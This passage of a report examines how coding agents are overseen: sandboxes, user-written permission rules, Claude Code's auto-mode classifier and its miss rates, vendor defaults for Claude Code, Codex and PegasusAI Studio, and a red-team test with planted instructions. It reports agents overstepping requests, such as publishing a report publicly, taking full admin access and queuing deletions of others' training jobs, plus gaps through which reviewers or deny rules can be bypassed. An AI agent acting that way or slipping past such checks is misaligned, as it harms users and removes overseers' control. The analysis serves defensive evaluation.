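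An agent can still delete or corrupt anything inside the sandbox. The sandbox can also interfere with legitimate work, such as running tests or downloading a package, and many products then ask the user to run the command outside it. A poor fit between the sandbox and the work was a factor in 41 of the 290 reports Zhong and colleagues studied, and repeated requests to bypass the sandbox led users to turn it off. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, since someone has to configure it for each new capability.

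#### Rules written by users

A rule such as "never delete anything" settles many decisions at once. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

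One group decided on every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and left the other ten to the participant. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Decided on every action | Model's help | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
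| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model's help, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably save time.

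The rules were weak because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead under the rules. For private information, "never" would have blocked the two excess actions without blocking any necessary ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known this because they set the rules before seeing the day's actions.

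The results from the group with the model's help are a warning about every remedy that relies on a final human decision. The model correctly passed all seven excess actions to the participants, who still approved 46.1% of them. Fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason, because the participants had only ten requests to answer.

Participants had nothing real at stake, and they may have welcomed some of the "excess". In the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Of the 35 people with their own rules, 19 joined after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them.

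People might find it easier to commit to narrower rules. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that turns each of the user's answers into a limited permission. When an agent asks to search for prices, for example, the user can allow searches in the sales folder only. If the agent later tries to search the whole home folder, the user gets a new request. In a study, 16 people gave these limited, lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as they gave blanket permissions in the ordinary system, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash.

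ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 actions that crossed a boundary in records of 50 real agent sessions. It uses fixed rules to detect them, so authority stays with the user. But unless the user has forbidden an action outright, detecting it only leads to another request for approval, which the user may grant as readily as Yan's participants did.

#### Automated reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions. According to Anthropic, tools that only read files and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow run without going through the classifier. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can normally reverse them with version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

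The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about that action more carefully. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad action.

A blocked action goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. A wrongful block therefore usually leads to one retry. Of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together 0.4%.

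The classifier's miss rate depends on the test:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that exceeded what a user had asked for | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| 1,053 commands planted among testers' requests | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic's fixes | 7% |

The first figure is the most relevant to an agent that isn't malicious, but it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Santos-Grueiro found that agent products had the same gap between an approval and the action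 it covers.

Human review would have added little to the classifier in the test with planted commands. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A careful reviewer might add much more, and Anthropic warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review of critical infrastructure.

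Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm. The percentages also don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall, because they cover only flagged sessions.

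Auto mode moves authority over most risky actions from a person to a model, as Codex does when a model replaces the user as reviewer. The user still sets the limits and can add actions that the classifier must always refuse. The move may reduce harm for an operator whose reviewers approve almost everything, but it also means one supplier's update can change the reviewer and the agent at once.

#### Selection by risk

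An operator can have people first review the proposals most likely to do damage. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for 120 proposals. Fixed rules might send the reviewer 40 of them because they touch payments, permissions or anything irreversible. At five minutes each, those take 200 minutes, which leaves 160 minutes to check a random 32 of the other 80.

Without the random sample, nobody would learn that a harmful type of change had been getting a low rank. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in 320 sampled proposals over ten days, the rule of three, under its usual conditions, puts the rate of harmful changes in the low-risk group below about 1%.

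Selecting which actions to review also makes each review more likely to find a harmful one. As a made-up example, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 10 are harmful. At the error rates that Anthropic first reported, auto mode's classifier would block about 40 good actions and 8 harmful ones. Reviewing those 48 would take a person four hours, and about one in six would be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 if the person reviewed everything. The classifier would miss about two harmful actions a day, so the reviewer would never see them.

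In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of the developers surveyed already used AI to decide which changes within a pull request deserved their attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. The reviewer still decides on whatever they open, but if nobody reads the rest, the model's ranking works as an approval. Fixed rules based on facts such as a file's location avoid this, but they miss dangers that nobody has listed.

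#### Batch review and clearer requests

People can judge a result more easily than a command. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that lets an agent run such commands while holding back their changes. The agent can see what each command did to the files and undo it. At the end, the user sees all the changes together, and the user, not the agent, decides whether to keep them. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

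The team tested Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, for instance when a setup script overwrote the project's settings. The user could still reverse that damage, but only if they spotted it in the final review.

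On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. That count includes only requests that made the agent wait, and leaves out the final review on which the design depends. A program also answered every request, so the test measured how often YoloFS interrupts people but not how well they review. A user who has to check 60 changed files at the end of the day may skim them, just as they would have skimmed 60 requests. Batches work best when they are small and each contains one kind of change, because an unusual change is then easier to notice.

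When an action needs approval in advance, the request can describe the effect instead of the command. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a script with error handling and a search. YoloFS would instead name the file and the type of access. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests also make clear whether the user can reverse the action, since a mistaken approval matters much less if they can.

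Neither team measured whether clearer requests lead to better decisions. Yan's results suggest that clear wording alone will not be enough. Every request in that study described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, and people still approved many actions they had never asked for. Anthropic's data is more encouraging, because users reject only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that people do not approve everything an agent proposes. An operator might get more useful review by asking for one decision about a repair plan than for 20 about its steps, as long as the executor then holds the agent to the plan.

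### Testing the reviewers

Approval counts cannot tell an operator whether review works, but planted proposals can. Suppose the operator adds two harmful proposals a day to the reviewer's queue, with the executor set to refuse them whatever the answer. After 20 working days there have been 40. If the reviewer caught 30, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. (The numbers are invented.)

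The planted proposals need to resemble the mistakes the subsystem makes. A reviewer can reject a command to erase the disk at a glance, but has to understand the proposal to reject a plausible repair to the wrong service. The operator should also decide beforehand what to do if the reviewer catches too few planted proposals. Lowering the cap on proposals gives the reviewer more time for each one. If the catch rate stays low after that, the problem is probably the information in the request or the reviewer's knowledge of the system, and the operator should not count that person's approval as a safeguard until the rate improves.

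## What do laboratories and software companies ship by default?

Operators who have not tested their reviewers rely on someone else's judgement, usually the vendor's, of how much review an agent needs. That judgement is easy to examine in coding agents because their vendors publish the settings in detail. Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions in a mode where a model, rather than a person, reviews risky actions. OpenAI's Codex limits where the agent can write and asks a person when the agent needs to go beyond those limits. PegasusAI Studio, a university system for running scientific computations on shared machines, lets the agent edit the user's project but always asks before it submits a workflow (a set of linked computing jobs).

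The Claude Code defaults below are those Anthropic documented on 24 November 2026. The Codex defaults come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of 7 June 2026. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) describe their system as of November 2026 in *Pegasus AI Studio*.

| Product | What the agent may apply unasked | What needs approval | Does it start off? | Who can enable it | What stopping interrupts |
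|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactive session | Edits in the working folder, and other actions that the classifier allows | Actions that match the user's "ask" rules | No, auto mode is on | The user, unless an administrator has disabled auto mode | Running sessions leave auto mode; the effect on a command in progress is unknown |
| Claude Code, unattended run | Reads, and actions that the operator's rules allow | Most edits, commands and network requests, which fail if nobody has arranged an approval | Yes, auto mode is off | Whoever configures the run, unless an administrator has disabled auto mode | Unknown |
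| Codex on the user's computer | Edits and commands in the workspace, without network access | Edits elsewhere and network access | Workspace editing starts on; the automatic reviewer starts off | The user, within any limits an administrator sets | Unknown |
| PegasusAI Studio | Edits in the workflow and data directories | Other writes in the home directory, and every workflow submission | Editing starts on; acting without any confirmation starts off | Users can drop the prompts for routine shell commands; for the rest, unknown | Unknown |

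The last column has the most gaps, although an operator needs that information in an emergency. Its one partial answer is recent. Before version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, a session in auto mode stayed in it until the session ended, even if an administrator disabled the mode.

### Claude Code: a model reviews by default

Claude Code has six permission modes:

- Manual asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests.
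- "Accept edits" also lets the agent create, change and delete files in the working folder.
- Plan lets it research and write a plan, but not edit the source code.
- Auto passes most risky actions to the classifier.
- "Don't ask" refuses anything that would have led to a question.
- "Bypass permissions" skips nearly every check.

Manual mode is still named `default` in configuration files, although interactive sessions no longer start in it. Someone who reads only the file could easily misunderstand the setting.

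Auto mode's classifier blocks dozens of kinds of action, including production deployments and mass deletions in cloud storage, unless the user has specifically authorised them. Several of these blocks keep proposing separate from approving. By default, the agent may not merge a pull request that no person has approved, approve its own pull request, switch a production feature flag, or start another autonomous agent that runs without human approval or a sandbox.

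These blocks depend on a model's judgement, and the classifier misses some dangerous actions. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule wherever the user needs a firm guarantee, because such rules apply in every mode. An instruction like "don't push" in the conversation also makes the classifier block pushes, but the program does not store it as a rule, so it may disappear when the program condenses a long conversation.

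Deny rules match a command as written, but a feature called Code Mode lets the agent run shell commands in forms that the rules do not match. Jing's gate had a similar weakness when it received actions as command strings.

The default also allows some actions that a team might expect to be asked to approve. The agent can push code to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the main one, unless the content breaks another rule. If a company deploys automatically from the main branch, the code could reach customers before a person has read it. The company can prevent this by protecting the branch on the server or by adding an "ask" rule for pushes.

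#### What one approved plan releases

Plan mode comes close to the propose-only pattern, but approving a plan can give the agent authority well beyond it. The user can approve the plan and continue in auto mode, or approve it and review each edit by hand. In auto mode, the classifier evaluates the agent's actions using its own rules, the user's messages and the project's instructions. An executor that held the agent to the plan would instead compare every step with the approved plan.

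Users can also easily approve the plan by accident. Shift+Tab normally changes the permission mode, but at this prompt it approves the plan. A user who wants to leave plan mode without approving has to press Escape first.

#### Runs with nobody at the keyboard

Developers can also start Claude Code from a script, with nobody present to answer questions. These runs start in Manual mode, and any action that needs approval fails unless the developer has supplied a rule or a program to answer the request. The default is therefore stricter for unattended runs. This is safer, but it may tempt developers to write very broad rules to keep their scripts working.

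Until version 2.1.302, there was an exception. An unattended run could start in auto mode if it did not fetch Anthropic's feature flags, for example because the operator had turned off telemetry (the usage data a program sends to its vendor). Changing a privacy setting could thus have changed who reviewed the agent's actions. Operators who turn off a feature should check whether the program uses the same connection to read its safety settings.

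The program now acts more cautiously when other values are missing. If auto mode is unavailable, the session starts in Manual mode. If the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and returns no verdict on an action, the program blocks that action.

### Codex: a sandbox first, then a person

Codex controls its agent with a sandbox and an approval policy. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which determines where commands can write and whether they can reach the network. The approval policy determines when the agent has to stop and ask. By default, the agent can edit files and run commands in the current workspace without review, and it asks before leaving the workspace or using the network. Codex therefore relies mainly on the sandbox's fixed limits for routine work, while Claude Code's auto mode relies mainly on a model's judgement.

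The boundary does not protect the files inside it, so OpenAI's recommendation depends on whether the user can undo damage to them. When Codex starts, it checks whether the folder is under version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. Codex recommends letting the agent edit if it is, and read-only access otherwise. This applies the principle of matching autonomy to reversibility without any effort from the user. The check is rough, because version control cannot restore uncommitted work.

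Codex also keeps the workspace's `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders read-only. The first holds the project's history, and the other two hold instructions and settings for agents. The agent can change the code but not its own project settings from inside the sandbox.

The three products protect an agent's own settings in different ways. Codex keeps them in the read-only folders. PegasusAI Studio asks the user before any write outside the project directories, because an unreviewed change to the agent's configuration could alter its permissions. In nearly every mode, Claude Code does not automatically approve writes to certain "protected paths", as Anthropic explains, but in auto mode the classifier can allow them. Only Codex's protection does not depend on a person or a model making the right decision at the time of the write.

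Another Codex safeguard depends on how developers label their tools. When the agent uses an outside tool, an action always needs approval if the tool's description marks it as destructive. If the developer left out the mark, the rule would not be triggered, so operators should check the labels before connecting a tool.

#### A default can change under an existing configuration

*Agent approvals & security* listed a stricter policy called `untrusted`, under which Codex ran only known-safe read operations without asking. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a post on an independent blog, OpenAI removed that policy on 20 August 2026. Codex now fails to start a session if the configuration still names `untrusted`, so the user has to choose another policy.

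Stopping with an error is inconvenient, particularly in automated jobs, but it would have been worse for Codex to silently switch those users to the standard policy, because that would have removed a human check they had deliberately chosen. The standard policy requires approval only when the agent needs to leave the sandbox, so teams that want a person to review certain commands inside it now have to write rules for those commands.

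The same post describes a fault in the sandbox on Linux and Windows. Before version 0.150.0, the sandbox allowed access to a file path when it could not determine whether the rules permitted it. It now refuses access in that case. Even with the correct settings, an operator might have had a sandbox that failed open. The post relies partly on other commentators for these details, so operators should confirm them for the version they run.

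### PegasusAI Studio: free to edit, not to submit

Scientists use PegasusAI Studio to build workflows and run them on shared computing clusters. Thareja and colleagues describe its three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", the default, the agent makes changes itself but needs confirmation for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

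The default mainly distinguishes between editing a workflow and submitting it. An edit affects only that user's project, while a submitted workflow takes computing time from a shared pool. Submission therefore requires confirmation even if the user has grown tired of prompts for routine shell commands and turned them off.

Letting the agent edit the workflow without asking makes review harder, because many changes may accumulate before the user first has to make a decision. Studio checks that an edited workflow has valid syntax and a readable interface before planning it, but neither check shows whether the computation is the right one. Approval is most useful if the user reads the changes as well as the request to submit.

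In one case, the agent reconstructed images of the black hole in the galaxy M87. The first two runs failed because three of the four software containers had not been built correctly. With the user's approval, the agent repaired the containers and resubmitted the workflow, and all 55 jobs succeeded less than an hour after the first failure. The user had typed two prompts. The approvals did not prevent a quick repair, but Thareja and colleagues chose the cases themselves and did not compare the results with those of an unsupervised agent.

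#### Whose credentials does the agent use?

Every process in a user's Studio environment, including the agent, runs with that user's identity and job-submission credential. The agent therefore cannot do anything the user could not do, and the cluster's records connect each job to a responsible person, both of which shared facilities need.

It also means the agent's environment already contains the credential for the action it has to ask about. Studio relies on each coding agent's built-in permission mechanism to make the agent ask, rather than keeping the credential elsewhere. Under the strict definition of authority, this is a weaker separation than letting only a separate executor submit jobs. If the agent bypassed its own permission mechanism, the scheduler would accept the job as the user's.

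Thareja and colleagues have not moved any kind of action to autopilot. They first want evidence that the agent can perform it reliably without human correction. Studio collects some by asking the user, after a failed workflow has run again, whether the agent's suggestion fixed it. They had no answers to analyse when they wrote the paper, and most users so far have been the developers and collaborators who already know the underlying software. The cautious default is reasonable for a new system, but nobody has yet measured whether it is stricter than necessary.

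### Three meanings of "off by default"

Vendors use "off" for features, permissions and organisation-wide policies, and an operator who turns each of them on gets a different result.

ChatGPT's desktop app, which can also work on local files, does not let users select a permission mode that is off. According to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), the Chinese edition of its guide dated 3 September 2026, a user has to enable automatic review or full access in the app's settings before either appears in the permissions menu. Enabling a mode does not select it or change any existing chat, so the agent gains no new freedom until the user makes a second choice.

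When a permission is off, the agent runs but cannot do one particular thing. Codex, for instance, works normally with network access off as long as the task needs nothing from the internet. Once someone turns on a permission, it applies to whatever the agent does next, and they have no further choice to make.

An organisation-wide policy limits what users may choose. On Business and Enterprise plans, OpenAI lets administrators list the approval policies and sandbox modes that Codex users can select. A user's choice then works only if the list includes it:

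`mode in effect = a mode the user selects AND the organisation allows`

An administrator's policy can forbid full access for every user, but a policy that allows it does not turn it on for anyone. This is the same arrangement as Zhang and Zhang's ceiling, with the administrator setting the limit and each user working within it.

Policies from different companies can also interact in one product. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, can run Claude and Codex as well as Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that when a company's managed Copilot settings apply, the editor disables the Claude and Codex agents. Choosing a stricter permission mode for either agent does not re-enable it. An administrator who meant only to restrict Copilot could therefore disable two other agents.

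An agent can still run when its policy is off. Anthropic's browser extension, for example, has a side panel in which Claude can act on web pages. Anthropic says that on Enterprise plans the panel runs the older version until an administrator enables the newer Cowork system, so leaving the policy off only delays the upgrade.

#### When the thing that is off is a restriction

Codex has two network settings that default to false, with opposite effects on safety. One gives commands network access, and the other, `network_proxy`, restricts that access to destinations the user has allowed.

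| Network access | Restriction | What commands can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Nothing |
| Off | On | Nothing |
| On | Off | Any outside destination |
| On | On | Only destinations that the policy allows |

The shipped state, in the first row, is safe. But an operator who turns on network access and leaves the destination restriction off, as it is by default, moves to the third row, where the agent can send data anywhere. If the restriction were also on, with no destinations listed, commands couldn't reach anything outside until the operator added destinations. A safer design would turn on the restriction automatically whenever someone enables network access, so that the operator would have to remove it deliberately.

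Codex's detailed activity records also default to off. This protects users' privacy, since the records can include the text of prompts if an operator allows it. But an operator who gives Codex more freedom without turning on the records may find it hard to reconstruct what the agent did. Neither setting fits the rule that "off" is the cautious choice, so operators have to check whether each setting adds an ability or a safeguard.

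### How auto mode went from off to on

Anthropic's auto mode began as an option and became the default over several months of 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| At launch | Developers had to enable it with a command; in the desktop app, it was off until an organisation turned it on |
| 18–22 May | Available to users on the Pro plan |
| 1–5 June | Available by choice on three outside cloud platforms |
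| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans; still optional on Enterprise plans and for users who pay through the programming interface |
| By 24 November | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan |

Anthropic released auto mode in stages, and people could opt in for months before it became the default, as the company's launch instructions and its notes for May and June show. Anthropic kept it optional for large organisations after August so that administrators could examine it, and said it would notify them before changing their default.

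Users who had already chosen a mode kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. The new default therefore applied mainly to people who had never chosen a mode. They see a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode. A notice is weaker than a question because someone who ignores it is still switched to the new default.

Anthropic also made an exception for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. Their sessions still start in Manual mode unless someone selects another mode, and users can turn on auto mode themselves.

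Microsoft's reversal on automatic indexing in Azure is a reason not to treat the new default as final. Anthropic can reverse course quickly by turning off auto mode from its own servers. A session that receives the server's "off" response keeps the mode off until the session ends. This kill switch is separate from the switches that users and administrators control.

### How customers change what they receive

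After a few weeks of use, a product's permissions may be very different from its defaults, especially if the default settings require the user to answer many prompts.

In June 2026, when Manual mode was still the usual starting point, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that allowed anything run through an interpreter, such as Python. Interpreter rules permit almost as much, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

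With a rule like that, a session can display "Manual" while the agent is free to run almost any command. Anyone comparing products by their documented defaults would count that session's user as closely supervised. Together with the quarter of interactive sessions that started with permission checks off, these figures suggest that the old default protected many fewer people than its description implied.

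Manual and auto mode differ less than their names suggest. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code until the user leaves the mode, and sends the commands they covered to the classifier. Changing the default from Manual to auto mode therefore added a check for users with a blanket Python rule, but it loosened permissions for users who had read every request carefully, because a model replaced their review.

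Anthropic's figures cover only how people configure Claude Code, not Codex or PegasusAI Studio. Anthropic also names companies that use auto mode as their standard setting. Garner Health applied it to all 550 employees through managed settings. Gusto found that about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one action that the classifier refused. These examples show that large teams can work this way, but Anthropic selected them, so they are weak evidence about customers in general.

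#### The model matters as well as the mode

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to attack both products with planted instructions in July 2026. The testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, for 720 attempts per model and mode. The attacks were aimed at serious outcomes such as data theft or fraud.

| Agent | With an automatic reviewer | With checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
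| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

With the automatic reviewer in Codex on, about two-thirds fewer attacks succeeded. In Claude Code, the models resisted nearly all of the attacks even without a reviewer, so the test leaves little room to measure what auto mode added. The first column alone is not a fair way to compare the two reviewers, because they protected different models.

The testers had developed the attacks against an earlier Claude model, connected both products to the same custom browser tools, and did not test the protections in either company's own browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the results. The test still shows why an operator cannot judge a default by its settings alone, since the same setting may protect well with one model and poorly with another.

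### What the laboratories choose for themselves

OpenAI uses different Codex settings for its own work than the ones it ships. According to OpenAI, its internal configuration turns on the automatic reviewer, which is off by default for customers. It also forbids full access, so employees have to keep the agent inside the sandbox. A managed network policy permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

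The result is looser than the default in that a model can approve requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, but it is tighter in other respects, such as preventing employees from removing the boundary those requests concern. It is a useful example for operators who want fewer interruptions, because it keeps the second party that Chen and colleagues found was lost under full access.

Anthropic uses auto mode by default for all its internal work with Claude Code, and describes three actions the classifier stopped there. In the first, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the second, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. In the third, the agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods and had queued deletions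 that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

These are good examples of errors that an automatic reviewer can catch, but Anthropic doesn't say how many the reviewer missed. If the queued deletions would have worked, the agent already had the authority to destroy other people's training jobs, and only the classifier stopped it. With narrower credentials, the same command would have failed whether or not the classifier recognised the danger.
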